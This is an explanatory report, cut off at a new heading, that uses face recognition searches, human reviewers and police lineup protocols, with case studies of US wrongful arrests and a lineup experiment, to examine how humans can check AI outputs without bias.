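# Lineup protocols as a model for unbiased human verification of AI outputs

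## How face searches, human review and police lineups work

A police lineup is a test of a witness's memory. An officer shows the witness one suspect with several people whom the police know to be innocent, and asks whether the person who committed the crime is among them. Lineup protocols are the rules for choosing who appears beside the suspect, instructing the witness beforehand and recording the answer. Psychologists, courts and police forces have worked on these rules for decades, in large part to keep police suspicion from influencing the witness's answer.

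Anyone who checks an AI system's output has a related problem, because they have already seen the system's answer when they decide whether it is right. Police face searches involve both problems. Software finds photographs that resemble an unknown suspect, an officer decides whether one of them shows the right person, and that photograph may then go into a lineup. By March 2026, such searches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

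### From a photograph to a ranked list

Face recognition software can be used for verification or identification. Verification compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as when a border gate checks a traveler against a passport. Identification, which includes police face searches, compares a photograph of an unknown person with photographs of many known people. The photograph of the unknown person, often a still from a surveillance camera, is called the probe image, and the database of known faces is called the gallery. Galleries vary widely. The policy in the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) limits the department's searches to arrest and parole photographs unless senior officials approve an exception. The company Clearview AI claims to hold more than 70 billion images scraped from the internet.

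Before the software runs, an officer makes choices that affect the result. *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (Garvie, 2023), an article for the NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, lists three of these choices, which are the picture to use as the probe, the gallery to search, and the edits to make to the picture. Officers have pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, and the NYPD has submitted photographs of celebrities in place of the person it was looking for. The NYPD's current policy allows only brightness correction, cropping and rotation.

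The search itself has three steps in the account of the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Detection finds a face in the image. Feature extraction turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents it. Comparison sets that template against the templates in the gallery and produces a similarity score for each pair. The numbers in a template do not stand for anything as plain as the width of a nose. A neural network produces them, and its developers train it on pairs of photographs, adjusting it so that two pictures of one person score higher and pictures of two different people score lower. If *a* and *b* are two templates, a common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

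s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for the searches in its lineup experiment. Commercial products use their own scales.

A similarity score means little to someone who does not know which algorithm produced it. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 scored the pair at 6803.72, and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 scored it at 0.4118. Both scores count as strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that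 high with either algorithm. An NEC algorithm from 2014 scored the pair at 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is higher than Paravision's.

The score measures how alike two photographs are, not the probability that they show the same person, even when it looks like a percentage. That probability also depends on how many other people would have scored as high and on whether the right person is in the gallery at all. A description quoted by Garvie, which treats a 75% score as equivalent to an eyewitness who is 75% sure, is therefore misleading. Suppose one pair of strangers in a million reaches a certain score, and the police search a gallery of ten million people. About ten strangers will reach it. Even if the right person is in the gallery and reaches it too, a face picked at random from that group would be wrong ten times in eleven.

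The software ranks the gallery by score and returns the highest-scoring faces as a list of candidates. The list's length depends on two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the lowest score a candidate may have (the threshold), according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, assumed lists of up to 200 faces for searches after a crime and up to six for searches from an officer's phone.

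Grother illustrates the settings with a search whose eight best scores start at 3.142 and 2.998 and fall to 0.016. If the police ask for eight candidates, they get even the one at 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, they get only the one at 3.142. The operator chooses the threshold and can change it. In another of Grother's examples, modeled on Clearview AI's product, a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the operator lowers it to 42 and gets two leads.

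A search that returns a list of fixed length always ranks some face first. If the gallery holds no photograph of the person in the probe image, the software still returns the nearest faces, in the same format as a correct answer. Garvie points out that all of these candidates are wrong, and Grother accordingly puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this situation at 100%. Grother's overall view of the technology is very favorable. He says that a search with a recent leading algorithm succeeds every time if the gallery contains the person, the photograph there is not too old, and the probe image is unaltered and reasonably clear. However, the police usually cannot know beforehand whether the gallery contains the person.

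A threshold helps with this but also removes some correct candidates. Researchers have also looked for other clues. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) aims to train a classifier on the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs, since many galleries hold several of each person. Presumably, the right person's other photographs should also rank high, while a look-alike may rank first because of a single photograph that happens to resemble the person in the search image.

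### Who checks the candidate

NIST calls the entries on a candidate list "hypothesized identities" and assumes that, in investigations, human examiners will review perhaps dozens of them. This review is easy to confuse with two later tasks, because an officer may call the outcome of any of the three a "match".

In New York, the analyst is a trained investigator who compares each candidate's picture with the probe image, checking the eyes, ears, nose, mouth, chin, hairline, scars and tattoos. Other investigators then review the choice, and a supervisor approves or rejects it. In Britain, too, more than one officer typically looks at the candidates, according to the National Physical Laboratory. But Garvie wrote in 2023 that most US jurisdictions did not require analysts to be trained or certified, or to take notes on how they reached a conclusion. All these people are reviewers, as is someone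 who checks an AI model's answer against a document. They have the evidence in front of them and can go back to it as often as they like.

The detective decides what to do about the analyst's answer. Under the NYPD policy, an approved candidate is only a lead, so the detective has to find other evidence to justify an arrest or a search warrant. The detective is trying to establish whether this person committed the crime, and much of the relevant evidence can be unrelated to the shape of a face, such as where the person was that day or whether they knew the victim. In practice the two jobs can overlap. The policy gives the background check on a candidate to the investigator who asked for the search, while the NYPD's public web page gives it to the investigators who compare the faces.

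The witness compares a picture with a memory, usually of a stranger they saw once and often briefly. Argueta and colleagues describe how a face search can lead to a lineup. The police take the top-ranked candidate, or the one an analyst picked from the top of the list, and put that photograph or another of the same person into the lineup. The witness saw the actual person, which the analyst never did, but cannot go back for a second look as the analyst can with the original image.

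### Lineups and showups

Most American lineups today consist of photographs. In the standard form described in the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), the witness sees the suspect and five fillers, who are people known to be innocent. Police often arrange the six photographs in two rows of three, called a "six-pack". British lineups commonly have nine faces. An officer may show the photographs all at once or one at a time, and specialists have not settled which is better. Some jurisdictions still hold live lineups, but the National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) notes that these take a lot of staff time, may require a lawyer's presence, and depend on finding several people who look enough like the suspect.

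Yates (2017), then Deputy Attorney General, set out the photo array procedure for US federal agencies in *Eyewitness Identification*. Each array should contain one suspect and at least five fillers. The fillers should fit the witness's description of the culprit well enough that the suspect does not stand out, but not look so similar that someone who knew the suspect would struggle to pick out the right face. If the suspect has a scar, the officer can find fillers with scars, edit a scar into their photographs, or black out the same spot on every photograph. The array should not show names or arrest histories. The officer tells the witness that the culprit may or may not be in the array, and that it is fine to recognize nobody.

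The witness can then choose the suspect, a filler or no one. If the witness chooses a filler, the police know this is a mistake, because they know the filler is innocent. Including fillers therefore gives an innocent suspect some protection, and the choice of a filler also gives the police information about the witness.

A showup has no such safeguard. The police show the witness one person and ask whether this is the culprit, typically near the scene and within about two hours of the crime, partly so that they can release an innocent person quickly. But because the witness sees only one person, they may well infer that the police think they have caught the culprit. A mistaken yes also looks exactly like a correct one. The US Supreme Court observed in 1967 that the practice had been "widely condemned". Police sometimes do the same thing with a single photograph, mostly when the witness already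 knows the person.

In a one-to-one comparison, an analyst receives one candidate and has to say whether it matches the probe image. The analyst is in much the same position as a witness shown a single suspect, but works from a picture instead of a memory. Garvie likens an officer working through a long candidate list to a witness viewing a photo array, but the resemblance is only partial. No candidate is known in advance to be wrong, so the list contains no fillers, and a mistaken choice looks like any other. The list is also ordered by similarity, often with scores, and sometimes shows each person's arrest record next to the photograph. The federal procedure for photo arrays allows no such information beside a face.

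### Two ways of being led

Extra information of this kind can affect what a reviewer sees. NIST's *bias, contextual*, an entry in a lexicon of forensic terms, defines contextual bias as a tendency for knowledge of a case to affect the impartial collection, perception or interpretation of evidence. Here the term means, slightly more narrowly, a shift in judgement caused by information that is irrelevant to the comparison. *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court* gives the everyday example that people judge two faces to be more alike when they believe the two are related. In a face search, an analyst who knows that a candidate has a conviction for the same type of crime may find that the candidate looks more like the person in the probe image.

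*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The podcast episode *Traction Heroes Ep 34 Automation Complacency* (2026) gives the example of a speaker named Harry, who followed a GPS device's directions to the airport, ended up in a remote part of Virginia and almost missed the flight. There were presumably signs along the way that the route was wrong. In a face search, a top-ranked candidate with a high score is like the GPS directions, and the reviewer has to notice the ear or scar that does not match.

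The two biases call for different treatment. A police force can withhold an arrest record from the analyst, who does not need it to compare two faces. But the analyst has to see the candidate at some point during the check, because the candidate is what is being checked. This leaves the problem of how a person can check a machine's proposal without being led by it.

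## How human checks failed in documented wrongful arrests

In the known wrongful arrests, the software only proposed a name. People then failed to reject it, sometimes five or six of them in a row. Some never compared the faces at all, and others compared them knowing which face the software had picked. In several cases the police showed a witness a lookalike. In most cases they also had evidence suggesting the suspect was innocent, or could easily have found it. All the cases are American, and many of the details come from lawsuits that courts have yet to decide.

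### Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security cameras never got a clear view of his face. Five months later, the Detroit police asked the Michigan State Police to run a facial recognition search on stills from the video.

Jennifer Coulson, the examiner who ran the search, described it under oath in the lawsuit that the ACLU brought for Williams (*Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson*, ACLU, 2024). She chose one of three stills, cropped out the other people and ran it through three algorithms. Two of them searched Michigan's driver's license photos and mugshots, and each returned 243 candidates, the number they always return if they return any. The third searched an FBI database and returned nothing, and Coulson did not ask why.

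Robert Williams was ninth on the list from Rank One's algorithm and did not appear on the list from NEC's. Coulson knew this, and when a lawyer asked what she did with the information, she answered, "Nothing." The photo that came up was an expired license photo, and his newer one did not come up as a likely match, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Both facts were reasons to doubt the match, though neither proved it wrong, since an algorithm can miss the right person when the image is poor. Coulson could have looked into both from her desk.

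She then compared the faces one by one. The lists ran from most to least similar, with the score directly below each photograph. Coulson testified that she does not look at the scores, though she can see them, and that she knows how the software orders the list. She typically compares about 25 candidates if the probe image is clear and up to 150 if it is not. She could not recall how many she compared this time, or whether she carried on after reaching Williams. Her practice was to write up only comparisons that produced a lead, so there is no record of which faces she rejected or why. She did remember the likenesses, and said that she "loved" the tip of his nose and his facial hair growth pattern. (The lawyer had asked her for similarities, so it proves little that she listed no differences.)

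Angela Yankowski, Coulson's supervisor's supervisor, did the peer review and agreed with the result. She received the lead report but not the candidate lists or Coulson's notes on the comparison. She therefore made a one-to-one comparison, already knew Coulson's conclusion, and could not see from the report that NEC's list lacked Williams. In his questions, the city's lawyer stressed that Coulson had judged the image suitable and that her peer had agreed. Coulson called the result a "viable candidate", someone for the police to look into, and the report warned that the result was not probable cause for an arrest.

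Williams's lawyers allege that the Detroit detective, Donald Bussa, investigated very little. He put Williams's current license photo into a six-photo lineup. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, so he showed the lineup to a security consultant who had not been in the store and had only watched the video. Another detective had already told her about the face recognition match. She held a still from the video while she looked at the photos, and Bussa stood nearby. If this is right, the lineup tested nobody's memory, and the consultant was a third reviewer comparing Williams with the same poor images that Coulson had used. A salesperson who had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds never viewed the lineup. The police also had a license plate from other thefts that Bussa linked to the same man, and the plate had no connection to Williams.

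Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. A sergeant with no investigative experience approved it, and then the prosecutor's office and a magistrate did too. According to the complaint, neither the prosecutors nor the magistrate received the video, and Bussa did not mention in the request that the consultant was not an eyewitness. The prosecutors and magistrate could not compare the faces, so their approval did not help confirm that this was the right man.

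The police arrested Williams in January 2020 and jailed him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held a still from the video up to his face, and the officers realized he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, later called the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

### Witnesses shown a lookalike

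Porcha Woodruff's case, also in Detroit, had an actual eyewitness. The magazine Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes how a driver picked up a woman, took her to a liquor store and a gas station, and dropped her off elsewhere, where someone took his car at gunpoint. The lead detective watched the gas station's video and asked an analyst to run a face search on a woman who had returned with the driver's phone. The search listed Woodruff as a possible match, and a few days later the driver picked her out of a six-photo lineup.

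Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in February 2023, about two weeks after the carjacking. Rouse points out in *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* that the victim had indicated that the carjacker was not pregnant. Woodruff spent eleven hours in jail, and the case against her lasted a month.

A lineup like this can go wrong even if the officer follows the usual rules. The software picks a suspect who resembles a picture of the culprit, while the officer usually picks fillers who fit a verbal description. An innocent suspect can then easily look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do. ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups that a face search had tainted in this way. Detroit has since restricted such lineups under its settlement with Williams.

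In Christopher Gatlin's case, near St. Louis, the lineup at first worked as it should. A security guard who remembered little of an assault narrowed six photographs down to two, then set Gatlin's aside and chose the other man, presumably a filler. This gave the detective good reason to doubt that the guard could identify his attacker, and it was no evidence against Gatlin. But according to Inquest, the detective told the guard to "think about the characteristics" of the attackers, then to cover the top of the photographs with his hand to help him picture a hat. The guard picked Gatlin, and the detective said "OK!" and told him to sign the photograph. The attacker in the probe image had worn a hood and a surgical mask. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

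A Detroit teacher whose phone had been snatched and broken told police that the culprit was a former student called Terry. After a face search suggested Michael Oliver instead, the police dropped this lead without interviewing any students, and the teacher then picked Oliver from a lineup. Oliver had a narrower face than the culprit, and tattoos on his arms and above one eyebrow that the culprit lacked. Prosecutors insisted that he could have gotten the tattoos in the two months before his arrest.

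### Officers who compared the faces themselves

Sometimes there is no witness, and a detective's own comparison is the only confirmation. Yu and Wessler describe such a case involving Kimberlee Williams, an ACLU client whose case is unrelated to Robert Williams's. In late 2019 and early 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent the culprit's picture to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. A member ran a face search and replied with the name and photograph of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

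The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. What had started as a software result now looked like a human identification of someone whom other police already suspected. The detectives compared the photographs and thought that the two women looked similar. This added little, because the software had picked Williams for that similarity in the first place. (FBI fingerprint examiners made a comparable mistake in 2004, when they confirmed a wrong match to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer.)

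In one of the incidents, the culprit used a fraudulent check made out to a name not connected to the bank accounts, and nobody investigated that name. Williams spent six months in jail, although social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the incident.

A more careful look at the pictures might not have prevented this. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a reviewer may be unable to correct face recognition software's errors, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors fall on difficult cases. When two strangers look alike, evidence unrelated to their faces is most likely to clear the innocent one.

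### Evidence that pointed elsewhere

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that, according to Robert Dillon's lawsuit, a face search on poor-quality images gave "a 93% match" with him. The figure was presumably a similarity score, not the probability that he was the suspect. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. The police arrested him in August 2024.

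The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant knew of evidence in Dillon's favor and left it out. A search of license plate reader records indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the day of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which made little sense for someone living near Fort Myers. Dillon also firmly denied the accusation and had distinctive features that the suspect lacked. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) repeats these allegations. If the allegations are true, the police ran an independent check and disregarded it when the result favored Dillon.

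Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the face search system and is one of the defendants, told ABC News it was "patently false" that it had failed to train officers. It said its training makes clear that results are never "matches", and that liability rests solely with any officer who arrested someone on that basis. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office said they could not comment.

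Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, was more than 1,200 miles from the bank frauds that police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating. Her bank records showed this, but prosecutors had charged her with eight felonies before anyone on the police side used them. In her lawsuit, described in TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Lipps alleges that the Fargo detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman on the surveillance video. She also alleges that the facial recognition search used the photograph on the culprit's fake ID instead of the video, and that the detective did not disclose this. The face on a fake ID need not belong to the person holding it, so even a correct match could have found the wrong woman. Police in neighboring West Fargo allegedly considered the search result insufficient on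 its own for charges. TechSpot reports no reply from the city or the detective.

US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025 and she was released on Christmas Eve, so she spent between 146 and 176 days in jail. TechSpot's headline gives six months, and the Federation of American Scientists gives nearly six. TechSpot's article also gives 108 days, but that covers only her time in the Tennessee jail, before her transfer to North Dakota.

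In New Jersey, police ran a facial recognition search on a photograph from a fake ID, and the lead detective decided that it matched Nijeer Parks's license photo. He showed Parks's photo to an eyewitness, who confirmed the match. Yu and Wessler write that the police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Parks also had a receipt placing him thirty miles away, but he spent ten days in jail and seriously considered a plea deal. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams even though he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they were looking for.

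### The ruling in Osorio's lawsuit

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fraudulent check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), reports that the search returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and another man's Facebook profile. Osorio's lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose him. It alleges that Osorio and the culprit looked very different, and that Kilmer did nothing more to confirm the match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

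Osorio sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. A plaintiff must show one to overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials from many claims for damages. On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio.

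At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The judge therefore has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio says or that Kilmer owes him anything. Kilmer can still contest the facts, and may be able to raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. Other courts do not have to follow the decision. The passages in ID Tech's report also do not specify what counts as corroboration. Detroit police could have said that the consultant's choice corroborated the search that led them to Robert Williams.

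### Searches that courts and defendants never hear about

Osorio could challenge the face search because he knew about it. Rouse argues that many defendants never find out about the search because of what he calls "witness-washing". The police find a suspect with a face search and show the suspect's photograph to a witness, and prosecutors then present only the witness's identification. Rouse estimates that US police use face recognition in tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year. He counts only three appellate decisions that examined the technology in the 24 years after a police department first adopted it in 2001, and none evaluated its reliability.

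One of these decisions, from a Maryland court in 2017, contains the main argument against disclosure. The court held that reliability "does not matter" because the computer's identification is not evidence at trial and only puts the investigator on the right track. That argument would be reasonable if a search did nothing else, but in Woodruff's case the search determined whose photograph the witness saw, so the witness's identification depended on it too.

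Police accused Francisco Arteaga of robbing a cellphone shop at gunpoint. A New Jersey state police center had searched for the robber's face, found no match, and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the video to the NYPD, whose search returned Arteaga as a match. Two store employees then picked him from separate lineups. Arteaga sought information about the search, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to it. According to Inquest, the ruling helped him little, largely because the state successfully argued that the court had no power to compel the records. Arteaga, who had an alibi, pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

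Police sometimes hide a face recognition search from the judge as well. In a Cleveland murder case, a detective sought a search warrant by saying that police had "received an identification" of the suspect from a "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies. The brief summarized in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) accuses him of removing every mention of face recognition from his affidavit. The search had in fact returned "multiple photos of multiple people". According to the ACLU of Ohio, the trial judge threw out the evidence that police found in the suspect's home, and prosecutors appealed. Hiding the search is a problem whether or not the suspect is innocent.

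A search is harder to contest when the defense lawyer learns of it late. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that by the time the defense receives the file, the case may rest on evidence police found after the search, such as a vehicle or a confession, with no record of how they got the suspect's name. According to the ACLU of Michigan, Detroit's settlement now requires examiners to give detectives, courts and attorneys critical information about their searches, including what made the searches less reliable.

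### Why counts differ, and why they give no error rate

The Federation of American Scientists' count of at least nine wrongful arrests is lower than others from 2026. Yu and Wessler listed fourteen, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen in June. New arrests cannot explain the gap, because all fourteen on the ACLU list had happened by August 2025. Some cases take years to surface, such as that of Kimberlee Williams, who was arrested in 2021 but was the last person added to the list.

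The counts may also differ in what they include. Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno began with an alert from a casino's face recognition system, and Kimberlee Williams's began with a search by an unidentified member of a mailing list. A count limited to police searches could leave both out. Even the list of fourteen is incomplete, as it omits Osorio and "Nick", a Jacksonville father whose case Payne (2026) reported in September in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

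The fourteen known cases don't show how often face recognition searches lead to wrongful arrests. They are few compared with the 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition that the NYPD made in its first five years of using it, or the nearly one million searches that Clearview AI said in 2023 it had run for US police. But the known cases come from different places and years, and they include only those in which someone discovered the search, established the mistake and made it public. An innocent person who pleads guilty, or whose charges prosecutors drop without explanation, may never be counted.

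Much larger figures are not reliable error rates either. Craig, the Detroit police chief, said the technology would misidentify people 96 percent of the time if police used it by itself, but he was describing unchecked software, not measuring how often reviewers err. A lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* alleges thousands of unlawful arrests in that city. Even if the allegation is true, it does not give the number of mistaken identities, because an arrest can be unlawful for lack of evidence even when the person is guilty.

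The cases also cannot show how often human checks succeed. A reviewer who rejects a wrong candidate prevents an arrest, so no lawsuit follows. Coulson did not write up the comparisons that produced no lead. Calculating reviewers' failure rate would require knowing how many wrong candidates they saw and how many of those they approved.

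## Deciding whether a further check adds independent evidence

The first step in designing a check is to choose the kind of test, based mainly on whether it can fail independently of the previous one. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high, stepping on it again will give the same wrong answer. A friend's scale may be wrong too, but probably not by the same two kilos.

A face search and a lineup both judge resemblance, although the software compares pictures and the witness relies on memory. If the software returns an innocent person, that person probably looks like the culprit, so the witness can make the same mistake.

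Fitzgerald (2026), in *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, contrasts a face-search lead with a fingerprint lead, using the case of Brandon Mayfield. The FBI wrongly matched Mayfield to a print from the 2004 Madrid bombings that belonged to a man named Ouhnane Daoud. Fingerprint ridges are unrelated to the shape of a face, so there was no reason to expect Mayfield to look like Daoud, and a witness who had seen Daoud would have had no special reason to pick Mayfield from a lineup. A second fingerprint examiner was a much worse check because the two prints were similar. A face search selects people who look like the culprit, so a fingerprint comparison would then be a better second test than a lineup.

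Fitzgerald, a psychologist, also counts composite sketches and chance sightings on the street as leads based on appearance. A victim accused Thomas Haynesworth, who was innocent, after seeing him on the street, and four more victims then identified him in lineups. Five identifications would be very strong evidence if the witnesses' errors were independent, but all five were presumably reacting to his resemblance to the real culprit.

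Police met this problem long before face recognition, with mug books, large collections of photographs of people arrested in the past. A witness looks through the book, and the police may then put the person the witness picked into a lineup. *The Importance of Knowing How a Person Became the Suspect*, by Lindsay, Bertrand and Smith, cites an experiment in which about 95% of witnesses to a staged crime picked at least one innocent person from several hundred photographs. Innocent picks outnumbered picks of the "criminal" by about eight to one. The paper warns against treating the later lineup as untainted evidence. With a mug book, the same witness makes both judgements and may recognise the person in the lineup from the photograph. A face search avoids that, but it goes through far more faces and so can find a much better lookalike.

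### The Notre Dame experiment

Argueta and colleagues measured the effect with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. They built three galleries from police booking photographs of adult Black men, with 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. They then chose eight men to play the culprit and searched each gallery for the face most similar to each culprit's probe image. They left out the culprit's own photographs, so the top result was always an innocent lookalike.

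Each student first held a photograph of the culprit and sorted eight more into two piles, four of the culprit and four of other men. They had to sort them correctly before going on, which took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, they saw six photographs one at a time, said yes or no to each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They could change their choice but could not go back to an earlier photograph.

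Every student did this for six culprits. Some lineups contained the culprit, and the others contained the lookalike from one of the galleries. Each culprit's five fillers stayed the same across lineups. They ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to the culprit in the 5,000-image gallery, so they resembled him, but less than the top match did.

| Person in the suspect's place | Students chose him | Students chose a filler | Students chose nobody |
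|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.90% | 14.71% | 30.39% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 images | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

Students chose the lookalike more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery. An innocent suspect who does not stand out in a lineup of six should get about one in six of the witnesses' choices. The lookalikes from the two smaller galleries got about one in five, and those from the largest got almost one in three. Most mistaken choices were still of fillers, so the police would have recognized them as mistakes.

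The software's measurements fit this explanation. The average cosine similarity between lookalike and culprit rose from 0.181 in the smallest gallery to 0.249 in the middle one and 0.406 in the largest, while the lookalike's similarity to the fillers hardly changed. However, increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 images barely changed the students' choices. The risk jumped only at the largest gallery, and it is hard to say from three points how it grows with size.

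The results on confidence are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Students who chose someone gave an average confidence of 6.18 when the lookalike came from the largest gallery, 5.44 for the middle gallery and 5.80 for the smallest. The largest gallery differed clearly only from the middle one (p = 0.012); its difference from the smallest could easily be chance (p = 0.205). These averages include students who chose fillers, so they do not isolate confidence in the lookalike. When the culprit was in the lineup, the average was 7.46, so confidence gave some indication of accuracy.

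Some of the paper's figures differ slightly between sections. The share of students who correctly chose the culprit is 53.92% in one place and 54.90% in another, but that is a difference of one lineup and does not matter here. It matters more that no student saw both a lineup with the culprit and one with a lookalike from the largest gallery, so the comparison between the two is between different students. Some of the faces also differ, because the researchers had to replace two of the six culprits before testing the largest gallery, and they drew that gallery from a later version of the photograph collection. Some of the increase from 8 to 20 percent may be due to these differences, but it is large enough that probably not all of it is.

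The task was also artificial. The students studied several clear photographs of a face, knew that a test was coming and took it a minute later. A robbery victim may have seen a moving face for a few seconds, weeks before the lineup. A weaker memory would presumably lead to fewer correct identifications and make a lookalike harder to tell from the culprit, so the problem would be worse in real lineups. But the students had nothing at stake, and a witness who knows that someone may go to prison might be more hesitant to choose. The researchers also used only Black men's faces and did not record the students' race, although people often find faces of another race harder to tell apart.

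The experiment left out the analyst who normally picks a candidate from the software's list. Argueta and colleagues doubt that an analyst would change the result much, because in a large gallery all the top candidates tend to look more like the culprit. They cite research by Clothier and colleagues, who found that examiners did worse with the candidate lists of newer, more accurate software, since those lists contained more easily confused faces. An analyst could even add to the problem by going through fifty similar faces and keeping the one that looks most like the culprit. That face would then have been selected for resemblance by a person as well as by the software, so a witness would probably find it similar too.

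Real galleries are much larger than 24,000 images. The one in Robert Williams's case had about 49 million, though only the part showing men like him would have mattered much. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be considerably stronger at that size. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test lookalikes from such a large gallery.

### What an identification is worth

These figures give a rough idea of how much an identification should change the police's view of a suspect. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect with how often they pick an innocent one:

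likelihood ratio = P(pick | guilty) / P(pick | innocent)

odds of guilt after the pick = odds of guilt before the pick × likelihood ratio

The ratio is 54.90 / 8.17, or about 6.7, with the smallest gallery and 54.90 / 20.19, or about 2.7, with the largest. If witnesses chose a lookalike as often as they chose the culprit, the ratio would be 1 and the identification would not be evidence of guilt.

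Suppose the police think there is a 10% chance that the suspect is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 9. An identification with a ratio of 6.7 raises the odds to about 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%. With a ratio of 2.7, the odds rise to only 0.30 to 1, or 23%. A detective who treats the second identification like the first will think the suspect is almost twice as likely to be guilty as he really is. (Lindsay and colleagues use a similar made-up case, in which an identification raises a 10% probability to only 20%.)

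The starting probability matters at least as much as the ratio:

| Chance of guilt before the lineup | After a pick, ratio 6.7 | After a pick, ratio 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 23% |
| 35% | 78% | 59% |
| 80% | 96% | 92% |

The 35% comes from a field study of the Houston police's robbery division that Lindsay and colleagues cite. The study's statistical model suggested that only 35% of the lineups contained a guilty suspect. For a face search, the corresponding figure depends on the probe image, the software and whether the culprit is in the gallery. It could be well above 80% for a clear image and a recent algorithm, and very low for a dark still of someone in a baseball cap.

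A larger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, so the search result itself may deserve more weight. The whole case against a suspect is therefore not necessarily weaker. But the lineup then adds less to the search result, and the police should not count the suspect's resemblance to the culprit as two separate pieces of evidence.

The formula's denominator should be the chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect whom a face search selected, but the police tend to use the chance for any innocent suspect. The two are about equal after a wrong fingerprint match, but the first is higher after a wrong face match.

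The value of 2.7 is uncertain. Even if every lineup counts as a separate observation, sampling error alone allows a range of about 1.8 to 4.1, and the experiment used only a few faces. The calculation is more useful for showing how its parts combine than for estimating how likely an actual suspect is to be guilty.

A lineup can also count in the suspect's favor. If the witness does not pick him, a 10% chance of guilt falls to about 6%, based on the figures for the largest gallery. The change is modest because the students also failed to pick the real culprit 45% of the time, but the police should take it into account.

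### Rules that ask for other evidence first

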